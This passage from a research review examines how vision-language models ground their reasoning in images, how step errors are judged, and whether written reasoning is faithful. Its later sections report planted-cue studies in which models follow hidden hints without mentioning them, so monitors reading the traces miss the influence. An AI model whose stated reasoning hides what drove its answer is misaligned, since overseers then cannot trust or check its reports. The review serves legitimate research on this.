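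A little direct evidence comes from *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of traces that models generated freely on everyday photographs and MathVista problems. It focused on transitions such as "However", where the model is often uncertain about the next word and where the study found that visual errors tend to begin. The models reflected without prompting in only 4 of 63 cases. When prompted, they corrected themselves in 8 of 72.

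That is 11%, far below even the photograph score in the planted-sentence test. The samples are small and the two tests select different items, so the size of the difference means little. But a lower figure is what one would expect if models tend to repeat their own misreadings.

### Does the image fade as the trace grows?

One explanation for why models don't check what they have written is that they use the image less and less as they write. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this visual forgetting. To test for it, they cut the reasoning trace at some point, insert a short claim about the image, and have the model answer yes or no. GPT-5 wrote the claims without seeing the question, and half of them are false. One false claim is that the right-angle square in a triangle marks the angle at vertex B.

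Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on these claims fell steadily as the interruption came later in the trace, approaching 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Tian and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct judgments of such claims and correct final answers. After this training, accuracy stayed near 90% throughout the trace.

This is better evidence of fading than attention scores, because it measures what the model can report about the image. But an interruption mid-trace is an unusual input. The untrained model may have become worse at handling a sudden yes-or-no question as the preceding text grew, while the trained model had practised this task. A useful control would insert equally simple claims about the problem text. If accuracy on those also fell, the difficulty wouldn't be specific to the image.

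#### Falling attention

Tian and colleagues also found that, in a MathVerse example, the share of Vision-R1's attention going to visual tokens fell to a negligible level as the model wrote its trace. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline when Qwen2.5-VL described the differences between two nearly identical photographs. In the early layers, much of the attention went to the system prompt instead of the images, and the images' share shrank further as the trace grew.

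Some of this decline is automatic. Attention weights add up to 1, so each new word in the trace takes some of the total. Suppose a figure has 400 visual tokens, the prompt has 100 text tokens, and each text token gets ten times the weight of a visual token. The figure's share is then

400 / (400 + 10 × 100) = 29%.

After 250 more tokens of reasoning, it is

400 / (400 + 10 × 350) = 10%.

The share has fallen by almost two thirds, even though the model still treats each visual token the same way relative to each text token. A falling share alone therefore doesn't show that the model has started to ignore the figure.

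#### Attention without checking

Other results suggest that attention isn't the main problem. Lyu and colleagues compared traces that adopted the false sentence with traces that recovered from it, across four models and all three domains. They found no statistically clear difference in attention to the image in 9 of the 12 comparisons. MiMo-VL-7B also concentrated its attention on the object in question, at 3.9 times the density of the rest of the photograph when it adopted the false claim and 3.8 times when it recovered. Lv and colleagues likewise describe cases where the model attends to the right part of the photographs but reports the wrong change.

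These findings are compatible with the reported decline because Lyu and colleagues measured only about the first 100 tokens after the planted sentence. But the findings show that a model can accept a false statement before attention has had much time to fade.

Directly increasing attention to the image hasn't helped much. When Lyu and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image, recovery changed by −2.7 points for InternVL3.5-8B and +0.5 for MiMo-VL-7B. When Tian and colleagues rewarded attention during training, average accuracy across six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct judgments about the image gave 56.0%. How the model uses visual information seems to matter more than how much it attends to the image.

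Phrases that sound like checking are also unreliable signs that a model is checking. Qian and colleagues show a trace in which attention to the image doesn't rise when the model writes "Let me check". When Lyu and colleagues inserted their own reminder, attention rose but returned to its usual level within about 30 tokens, whether or not the trace changed to the right answer.

### Longer reasoning still helps

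If models lose track of the image as they reason, they should sometimes do better by stopping early. Tian and colleagues tested this by making three 7-billion-parameter models answer at different points in their reasoning traces. Accuracy first rose substantially, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it ended more than two points below its peak. The effect was weaker on MathVerse, which is closer to the subject of this report. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the simpler visual structure of geometry problems.

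Among problems that Vision-R1 got wrong with its full trace, stopping it 20% of the way through gave the right answer for 4.5%, and stopping it at 60% gave the right answer for 8.8%. The model got 15.4% right at one or more of four stopping points. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the model had four chances to pick the right option on multiple-choice questions. The count also leaves out problems that the model got right with its full trace but wrong when stopped early.

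Showing the image again during the reasoning trace raised accuracy on MathVerse only slightly, from 52.4% to 53.4% for Vision-R1 and from 48.2% to 49.8% for VLAA-Thinker. The reinserted images had a lower resolution, so the full benefit might be larger, but these gains only weakly support the idea that forgetting the figure is the main limit on these models in diagram problems.

Models trained to reason at length generally do better on diagram problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 40.7% on MathVerse and 38.5% on Geometry3K. Vision-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, scores 52.4% and 49.0%. Its training included a large amount of extra data, so the longer traces may not account for the whole improvement.

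The traces in these experiments are also short by current standards, averaging under 300 tokens, so they can't show what happens over thousands. But they give a reason to doubt that length itself is the problem. After the training on visual claims, accuracy kept rising to the end of the trace instead of levelling off, though the traces averaged 284 tokens, close to Vision-R1's 291.

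## How steps are checked, and how often right answers rest on wrong steps

An error rate is only as reliable as the method that decides which steps are wrong. Lyu and colleagues knew where the false statement was because they had inserted it. In an ordinary trace, the errors could be anywhere. To find them, researchers mainly pay people to mark each step, ask a multimodal model to act as judge, or train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only its answer.

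### Marking steps by hand

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, had people mark each step of 2,866 solutions to problems with images, and published the result as a benchmark called VisualProcessBench. The problems come from five older benchmarks, including 1,026 from MathVerse. Of the 26,950 steps, the annotators marked 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as wrong and 2,674 as neutral, meaning they contain no reasoning or add nothing. Leaving out the neutral steps, 32% were wrong.

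That rate describes four models from 2024. GPT-4o wrote 870 of the solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 865, QvQ-72B-Preview 825 and InternVL2.5-78B 306.

Earlier benchmarks for text-only reasoning required finding only the first wrong step. Wang and colleagues wanted every wrong step found, because newer models sometimes correct themselves partway through. Most of the errors were in the middle of the solutions, which is a reason for caution about the planted-sentence test, because its false statement always came first.

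Thirteen annotators with at least a university degree finished the work in three days, or about 73 solutions per person per day. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent about six and a half minutes on each solution, or about 40 seconds on each step. They could skip problems they didn't understand. The researchers reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent back batches with mistakes.

Annotators also saw the correct answer. This helps them find the error in a solution with a wrong answer, but it may make them less suspicious of a solution with the right one. The isosceles trace for the circle problem has correct arithmetic and the right answer, 70°. To reject it, an annotator has to check where CA = CB came from, and 40 seconds isn't long for that. The labels are therefore probably more reliable for plain mistakes than for invented givens.

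They also don't record what kind of mistake each step contains. In the misread trace, "∠AOB = 110°" is clearly wrong, but the next step halves 110° correctly and gets a false result. Whether that step counts as wrong depends on whether the annotator judges the inference or the conclusion. The 32% could include many steps that only carry forward an earlier error.

### A model as judge

Marking steps by hand for every new model is slow, so Uppaal and colleagues use a multimodal model as the judge. The judge first writes a detailed description of the image to check the trace against, and splits the trace into steps. It then labels each step as perception or reasoning and compares only the perception steps with the image.

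The result is the share of perception steps that don't match the image:

ungrounded-step rate = ungrounded perception steps / all perception steps

Both counts cover a whole dataset, so a long trace affects the rate more than a short one.

This method would catch only one of the three faulty traces from the circle problem. The misread trace has one perception step, which is false, so its rate is 100%. The 210 trace reads the 140° correctly, and the judge doesn't check the subtraction because it is a deduction. In the isosceles trace, the judge might treat "CA = CB" as a premise and skip it. If it instead compares the statement with a figure where C is in the middle of the arc, the sides will look equal, and it will accept the invented given as grounded.

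#### Agreement with people

To test the judge, Uppaal and colleagues had ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, write traces for 300 questions covering maths, science and general images. Two of the researchers marked the steps by hand. The table shows how closely the marks from four judge models correlate with the human marks, on a measure whose maximum is 1.

| Judge | Number of perception steps | Number of ungrounded steps |
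|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The lower values in the second column make sense. A judge can usually tell from the wording alone that "the figure shows" introduces a perception step. To check whether the step is true, it has to read the figure, and it may make the same kind of misreading it is supposed to detect.

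These numbers compare the count of ungrounded steps in each trace, though, not the individual steps. If the annotators reject only the second step of a trace and the judge rejects only the fourth, they agree perfectly on that trace. The measure, an intraclass correlation called ICC(3,1), also ignores any constant difference between raters, so a judge that found exactly one more bad step than the annotators in every trace would score 1. The 0.69 therefore shows that the judge can tell better traces from worse ones to a useful extent, but not that the overall error rate it reports is right.

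A few traces with many ungrounded steps could also account for much of the correlation. The annotators found an average of 0.6 ungrounded steps per trace, but one trace had eight.

Agreement also varied by subject. On the MathVista questions, the closest to diagram problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.73 for ungrounded steps. On the school science questions it scored 0.56, below the 0.6 that the researchers treat as acceptable. For the third group, from MMMU, the researchers report 0.82 in one place and 0.70 in another for what appears to be the same test. The 0.82 row is identical to the one for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so it may be a copying error.

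Asking the judge to explain each label didn't help. The score for ungrounded steps fell from 0.69 to 0.65, though a change that small may mean little with 300 traces.

#### The rates it finds

Uppaal and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge four reasoning models, each with 7 billion parameters and each built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Benchmark | Ungrounded perception steps | Right answers |
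|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 55.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 78.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 30.7% |

All three benchmarks test general perception, so none of these rates measures how often steps are ungrounded in geometry problems. The rates do show that accuracy predicts grounding poorly. On MMVP, the model with the most right answers also has the highest share of ungrounded steps, and the model with the fewest right answers has the lowest.

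The judge may also miss many false perception steps on MMVP. ThinkLite-VL got 65% of the questions wrong on this benchmark, which is meant to test perception. The traces the annotators read had about 3.3 perception steps each. If the MMVP traces are similar, one false perception step behind each wrong answer would make about 20% of perception steps false, more than twice the reported 8.4%. Some wrong answers may have other causes, such as a badly formatted reply. But MMVP is also hard for the judge, and if it misses the same detail as the model, it will mark the false step as grounded.

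#### A detector that agrees with its relative

A judge can also look for errors while a model is still writing. Uppaal and colleagues compared several such detectors for choosing which steps the model should regenerate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 97.8 on ungrounded steps. ThinkLite-VL scored 30.8 when checking its own steps, and three detectors based on the model's internal activations scored between 8.9 and 25.4.

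The 97.8 was scored against labels from Claude Sonnet 4, a later model in the same family, so it measures how often two closely related models agree rather than how accurately the detector finds errors. Each model agrees much less well with people, at 0.66 and 0.69. Those figures are on a different scale and can't be compared directly with the 97.8, but the pattern is what we'd expect if the two models make many of the same mistakes. A fair test would score the detector against the human labels.

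The other detectors' low scores have the same weakness, because they also depend on Claude Sonnet 4's labels. Their training data was also limited, because ungrounded steps are rare and the training examples came from the first steps of each trace. A simple probe trained on those early steps did about 10 points worse on later ones.

#### Judges that approve almost everything

VisualProcessBench is a better test of judges because people labeled its steps. Wang and colleagues asked various models to mark each step as correct or wrong. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct steps and wrong steps.

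InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on wrong ones, for an average of 48.0. It called most steps correct. If we treat the two scores as covering all the steps together, the model flagged about 3,100 steps as wrong, and only about a third of them were. Since 32% of all steps are wrong, flagging steps at random would have worked about as well.

Stronger models did better, with GPT-4o scoring 60.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3. These scores are still modest, though a frontier model of late 2026 would probably score higher on the same steps.

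### Process reward models

A process reward model needs a large number of labelled steps for training, far more than people could mark at reasonable cost. Wang and colleagues generated theirs automatically. They took about 400,000 solutions containing 2 million steps. For each step, they had a model continue the solution from that point 16 times, and they computed

mc = continuations that reach the right answer / continuations sampled.

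A step counted as correct if mc was greater than zero, so one success in 16 was enough.

This label measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after the step, not whether the step is justified. In the 210 trace, a model continuing from "∠ACB = 210° − 140° = 70°" only has to repeat the 70°, so nearly every continuation succeeds and the subtraction counts as correct. The same goes for the invented givens in the isosceles trace. Training on these labels would teach the process reward model to approve unjustified steps that lead to right answers.

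A misread label can pass too, if the model occasionally recovers from it. Suppose each continuation has a probability p of reaching the right answer despite the error. The chance that the step counts as correct is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If p is 5%, the step passes 56% of the time. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that guesses at random has a p of 25%, and the step passes 99% of the time.

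The automatic method labelled only about 10% of steps as wrong, compared with 32% in the hand-marked set. The two sets contain different problems and solutions by different models, so the gap doesn't measure the method's leniency directly, but it is in the direction we'd expect. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, and the resulting model performed worse. They also tried labelling a step by whether it raised or lowered the success rate, which reduced the score on VisualProcessBench from 62.0 to 55.0. They blame noise in the estimates, which is plausible with only 16 continuations per step.

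#### Whose success rate?

The labels have another odd property, which Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, set out to deal with. The success rate depends on which model writes the continuations. Let r be the score that a process reward model gives to a partial solution, q₁ the success rate of the model that produced the training data, and q₂ the success rate of the model that is now solving the problem. Then

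r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The term r − q₁ is the process reward model's error. It was much larger on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems not used in training, than on new problems of a kind the model had trained on. The term q₁ − q₂ is the difference between the two solvers. If the current solver is weaker than the other, the scores are too high.

A process reward model trained this way predicts whether a particular kind of model will reach the right answer from a given step. People then use that prediction to judge whether the step is valid, but in geometry, a step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues the proof.

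Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, aims to improve the forecast. It attaches 20 small scoring networks to one multimodal model, InternVL3-8B, and learns which of them to rely on for each partial solution by checking their predictions against held-out success counts. It then shifts some weight towards the lower scores to offset the tendency to overestimate. On the vision-only version of MathVerse, the average squared error of the forecast fell from 0.227 for a standard process reward model to 0.185, which still means the forecast is typically off by about 43 percentage points.

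#### What a score of 62.23 means

The table shows how well process reward models and general models find wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, overall and on the MathVerse problems alone. Qiao and colleagues tested the last two models.

| Checker | Overall | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 62.8 |
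| VisualPRM (8B) | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Standard process reward model on InternVL3-8B | 59.79 | 59.65 |
| BayesianPRM on InternVL3-8B | 62.23 | 61.31 |

Qiao and colleagues, who published their result in October 2026, describe the 62.23 as a micro-F1 score over all the non-neutral steps. If that were literally true, their checker would do worse than one that called every step correct. When every step gets one of two labels, micro-F1 over both labels equals accuracy, and calling every step correct would score 68.3%.

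The score is more likely some average of the macro-F1 scores for the five source benchmarks, which range from 61.1 to 64.1. Wang and colleagues call their own overall score of this kind a "micro average", which may be where the name came from. Labelling steps at random in the right proportions gives a macro-F1 of 50, and calling every step correct gives about 41, so 62.23 is better than chance but far below the maximum of 100.

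A checker that flags 7,691 steps, exactly as many as are wrong, would score 62.2 if 48% of its flags were right. It would find about 3,700 of the wrong steps, miss about 4,000, and reject about 4,000 correct ones. A checker that flags more steps could get the same score by finding 70% of the wrong ones while rejecting about 6,500 correct ones. Neither would be good enough to grade a student's proof, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

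Progress on this measure has been slow. BayesianPRM clearly beats the three other process reward models that Qiao and colleagues trained on the same base model, which scored between 59.79 and 60.83. But VisualPRM had already reached 62.0 in 2025. All of these models learned from versions of the same automatic labels, which may limit their scores. The human labels may limit the scores too, since annotators spent 40 seconds on each step and even a perfect checker would disagree with any mistakes they made.

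Individual examples can look much better than the averages. In one published by Qiao and colleagues, the score falls from 0.977 to 0.041 at the eighth step, which is the first wrong one.

#### Useful for choosing answers

A process reward model can be weak at finding errors and still improve accuracy. Usually, another model writes several solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores each step and picks the solution with the highest average score. With 16 solutions per problem, BayesianPRM raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on vision-only MathVerse from 45.1% to 51.4%. Taking the most common answer without scoring steps gave 47.5%.

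By contrast, when InternVL2.5-8B judged its own solutions, choosing from eight per problem, its average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 33.2%. Choosing at random gave 33.0%.

These gains are useful, but they don't show that the chosen solutions have better steps. If the goal is only to pick the right answer, a high score for the isosceles trace is a success, because its answer is right. Finding out whether the reasoning is also sound would require a separate check of the chosen solutions.

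### Right answers with faulty traces

Finding out how often right answers come with bad reasoning requires reading the traces behind right answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *MATHOPEVAL*. They manually examined 100 randomly chosen outputs that contained reasoning, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones.

The paper reports that 33% of the correct answers had valid reasoning and 17% had wrong reasoning, but these percentages are almost certainly shares of all 100 outputs, because they add up to 50, the number of correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would leave half of those answers unaccounted for, and 33% of 50 is 16.5, which isn't a whole number of outputs. If they are shares of all outputs, 17 of the 50 correct answers, or 34%, rested on wrong reasoning. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%.

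The task was also unusual because the models worked with computer code that draws a figure, such as a triangle, a function plot or a bar chart, instead of finding angles or lengths. In a typical question, a model sees a figure, its code and an edited version of the figure, and has to choose the code that produces the edited version. If the edit adds a median to a triangle, a model could wrongly describe the new line as an angle bisector and still choose the right code.

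Lucky guesses could explain much of the result. The audited outputs probably came from the multiple-choice questions, since Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning only there. Those questions have four options, and average accuracy across models and prompts was about 45.5%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, it would reach that score by knowing 27% of the answers and guessing another 18% correctly, so 40% of its right answers would be lucky. The 34% in the audit is close to that, and may reflect the multiple-choice format more than how models reason when they have to produce an answer themselves.

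The benchmark covered nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and several much smaller ones. The audit pools their outputs and gives no rate for any single model, although a 3-billion-parameter model presumably guesses much more often than GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues attributed 86% of the 50 wrong answers to visual perception errors and only 2% to faulty reasoning. In SolidGeo, perception errors made up a much smaller share of failures, 34% to 41%. The task probably explains the difference, since choosing an edit mostly requires seeing what changed in the picture.

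#### A text-only comparison

The audit by Yue and Qu, described earlier, found a much higher rate without any images. Its checker, GPT-5.4, rejected 93% of the traces that reached the right answer. Even if the checker was wrong every time the problem text left a fact unclear, the rate would still be about 82%.

The two audits differ in almost every respect. Yue and Qu tested a small fine-tuned model on deliberately hard problems, where a model is most likely to reach the right answer without a proof. Their standard was also higher. GPT-5.4 checked whether the premises supported each trace, and a missing justification was enough to reject it. The shortcut "∠ACB = 90° − 20°" from the circle problem would probably fail that test, but a reader who only checks for errors might accept it.

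The 34% and 93% figures could therefore both be accurate. A rate of right answers with faulty traces is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to check the steps, the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model.

#### Containing an error and resting on one

The step-level rates suggest that faulty traces are common among right answers in small models in general. On MMEvalPro, 13.4% of ThinkLite-VL's perception steps were ungrounded. At 3.3 perception steps per trace, about 38% of traces would contain at least one ungrounded step if errors were independent. But the model got only 21% of the questions wrong. Even if every wrong answer had an ungrounded step, about a fifth of the right answers would too.

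This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster in the same trace, which would lower the figure, and because the number of steps per trace comes from a different sample of questions.

It also counts right answers that come with an ungrounded step even when the answer doesn't depend on that step, which the planted-sentence experiment showed is often the case. To separate harmless errors from errors like those in the isosceles trace, a checker would have to identify which steps the final line uses, much as the fact-tracking method in *Faithful-MR1* does for correct readings.

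#### Current frontier models

None of these rates was measured on a 2026 frontier model. The hand-marked solutions come from 2024, the ungrounded-step rates from 7-billion-parameter models, and the right-answer audits from older or smaller systems. They therefore don't establish that a third of a current model's right answers rest on bad reasoning.

Newer models should have a lower rate, at least on multiple-choice questions, because they have fewer questions left to guess on. In the simple model of guessing above, a solver gets 40% of its right answers by luck at 45.5% accuracy, but only about 4% at 90% accuracy.

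That doesn't remove the problem of unsupported steps, since a model can reach the right number through an invented given without guessing. *Sci-ρ* includes ten versions of each problem, and its results imply that about a fifth of GPT-5.4's right answers in maths came from problems that it got wrong in at least one other version. Those answers may still have sound traces. But if GPT-5.4 does reach right answers by unsupported steps, such steps are probably more common in that fifth than in the rest, so a human audit could start there.

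## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A perfect step checker would accept the correct proof for the circle problem, but that wouldn't show that the model used the proof to get 70°. The checker compares the trace with the figure and the rules of geometry, and neither contains evidence about what happened inside the model. To get that evidence, researchers have to change the prompt, the image or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

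### Two routes to 70°

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the same two routes to an answer as Uppaal and colleagues. Either the trace helps produce the answer, or the input leads directly to the answer and the trace only justifies it.

The token that gives the answer can depend on the written reasoning and, at the same time, directly on the problem and the figure, so the reasoning can be faithful to a greater or lesser degree.

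*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) raises the further possibility that a hidden variable produces both the written reasoning and the answer. A model that recognises the exercise could recall the standard proof and the answer of 70° together, so the two would agree even if neither caused the other.

Whether the steps are correct doesn't settle how the model reached its answer. A trace that misreads the figure can still show how the model got there, and a model can write a flawless proof it didn't use. Editing the trace can help. If researchers change the 110° in the misread trace to 120° and the model's answer moves from 55° to 60°, the written number must have influenced the answer. But if they change 140° to 120° in the correct proof and the answer stays at 70°, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have looked at the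 figure again and corrected the edit.

### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, researchers add an irrelevant cue to the input that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer and check whether the trace mentions the cue. If adding the note "a professor thinks the answer is 55°" changes a model's answer from 70° to 55°, but the trace mentions only inscribed angles, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

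Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to a summary by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, cues such as suggested answers changed the predictions of text-only models without being acknowledged in the written reasoning.

#### Cues in the image

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to images, using 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. GPT-4.1 classified each trace by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or didn't mention it.

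The written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, cited cues far more often than that of the other models, where cues almost never appeared. But even the reinforcement-trained models' reasoning cited image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever cited box thickness or position. In another test, models' reasoning cited the background as a basis for classifying a bird, but no model's reasoning cited a person's gender when the model had used it to predict hair colour.

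Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. If so, a model that assumed CA = CB because the two lengths look equal in the drawing would rarely write that reason down, since a drawing's appearance is not a legitimate reason for the assumption.

Some traces showed the cue's influence without mentioning the cue. The model reasoned correctly towards the right answer, then abruptly switched to another one. This happened more often when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. It happened less often with image cues, so it is a weaker warning sign for the cues that traces were already least likely to mention.

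#### More disclosure, more errors

In *Beyond What They Say* (November 2026), Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues tested whether a model that mentions a cue is also better at resisting it. In their main comparison, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes where it could answer correctly without cues. They added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option, and then also added a written hint for the same option.

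| Result | Marks on the image | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the planted answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Chose it and mentioned no cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Chose it and mentioned the marks | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

When given both cues, the model mentioned at least one of them far more often, but also followed them slightly more often. Most of the additional mentions were of the written hint, and the model still mentioned the visual marks in only 8 of its 49 errors. A monitor that counted any mention of a cue as disclosure would therefore miss most of the marks' influence.

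The fall in silent errors is clear. Total errors rose by only five scenes, and that rise isn't statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. One of the four models tested also didn't show the same pattern on polygons. Still, the example shows that a model can disclose cues more often without resisting them more often. Asking for visual evidence and an acknowledgement of cues had a similar effect on 40 of the polygon scenes. Silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still chose the planted answer 39 times.

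Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on commercial models. GPT-6 Luna followed the planted cues on 19 of 22 two-option questions about artistic style or visual similarity, but the cues never appeared in its explanations. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes, and its explanations included them every time. The tasks differ, so the results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that cues can still influence recent models without appearing in their explanations.

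#### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

When a cue changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace is incomplete, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that this alone doesn't make it unfaithful. A trace compresses a computation spread across many layers into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and the steps it includes may still be causes of the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question from small models, using questions without images, and calculated how often at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, this rate reached about 90% at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. They interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the models often use the hint but leave it out of a short trace.

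That interpretation is weaker than it looks, because the figure rises with k whenever a mention is possible at all. If each trace mentions the hint with probability q, the chance of at least one mention in k traces is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 13% and k = 16, the chance that at least one sample mentions the hint is 89%. A model could therefore score about 90% even if it left the hint out of 87% of its traces. The judge that looked for mentions was also unreliable. According to human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and false reports accumulate as the number of samples grows.

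The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sound, though. A planted-cue test can show that a trace leaves out a particular cause, but not that the stated steps had no effect. For someone grading a geometry solution, the omission may matter more, since the missing cause could be why the model accepted a given that it invented.

### Changing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that change the trace itself. The tests used a text-only model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Their four changes would apply to the circle problem as follows.

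| Change to the trace | Example | If the answer stays at 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | stop after "OA, OB and OC are equal" | the later steps weren't needed for the answer |
| Add a mistake | write 120° for 140° and let the model continue | the model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Replace it with dots | "..." instead of the proof | the written steps weren't needed |
| Reword it | the same steps in different words | the answer didn't depend on the exact phrasing |

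The results varied by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answers with the full trace and with no trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. Without a trace, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. The trace raised its accuracy on the algebra problems to 43%.

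Dots in place of a trace didn't improve accuracy on any task, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit of a trace. Rewording the trace made little difference, which counts against the idea that its wording carries useful hidden information. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces, perhaps because they could answer more questions directly.

Lanham and colleagues caution that if a trace changes the answer, the model didn't write the trace purely as a justification, but the trace can still misdescribe the computation. A trace written after the answer was settled could also happen to describe the computation accurately.

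#### Does the model use the reasoning or just the answer?

Reasoning traces often contain the answer before the model formally gives it. So if researchers swap in a different trace and the model's answer changes, the model may have used the new reasoning or just copied the answer from the new trace.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using 50 everyday photographs with recoloured objects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading cues and one of several prepared texts, then had it choose an answer.

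| Text supplied to the model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Its original trace, written with the cues present | 3 of 50 |
| Its trace from the version without cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only the answer from the version without cues | 38 of 50 |
| The trace without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

The bare answer helped more than the full reasoning, and the reasoning without the answer didn't help at all. This is a serious problem for any test that replaces whole traces. However, a model has very little to derive in a colour question, and most of the edited traces contained only generic remarks about how to approach the question. A trace for the circle problem could include that ∠AOB is 140° and that ∠ACB is half of it, but leave out the answer, 70°. If that raised the model's accuracy, copying the answer couldn't explain the gain.

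#### Text and images inside the trace

Some models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, and the crop becomes part of the trace. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, use these crops. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written part of the trace. In the other, the researchers replaced each crop with a randomly chosen region that barely overlapped it. The questions were about small details in high-resolution photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

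| Model and test set | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six changes from corrupted text are statistically significant, and none of the six from wrong crops is. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their traces.

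The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the researchers kept the text fixed when they changed the crops. If a model zooms in on a label and writes "the label reads 140°", replacing the crop afterwards leaves that sentence in place, so the answer can stay the same even if the model got the number from the original crop. The models also still had the full photograph. A fairer test would replace a crop and then let the model rewrite everything after it.

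Liu and colleagues have other evidence that the crops often played little part. GPT-4o answered 59% of the V* Bench questions correctly using only the crops from DeepEyes, and 41% using only those from Pixel-Reasoner, so many crops didn't contain the evidence needed for the answer. The researchers describe their interventions as a diagnostic probe, not strict proof of causation, which seems right.

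### Eighteen models on MathVerse

The most relevant evidence on diagram problems comes from Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, who tested 18 open-weight models from the Qwen and InternVL families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions, but not specially trained for long reasoning), and six were reasoning models. The main experiments used the 436 multiple-choice problems from MathVerse's text-dominant version, and the prompt limited the written reasoning for each problem to five short steps.

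After each reasoning step, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added the word "Answer:" and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. When the final answer was right, the probability of the right option generally rose through the trace. When it was wrong, that probability fell, while the probability of the option the model eventually chose stayed high or rose. The two groups of traces separated early, and the researchers describe this as inertia, meaning that later steps mostly reinforce an answer the model already prefers.

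The curves alone don't prove inertia. The researchers sorted the problems by final result, so the curves had to separate by the end. They could also separate early because some problems are easier and start with a higher probability of a right answer.

#### When does the answer stop changing?

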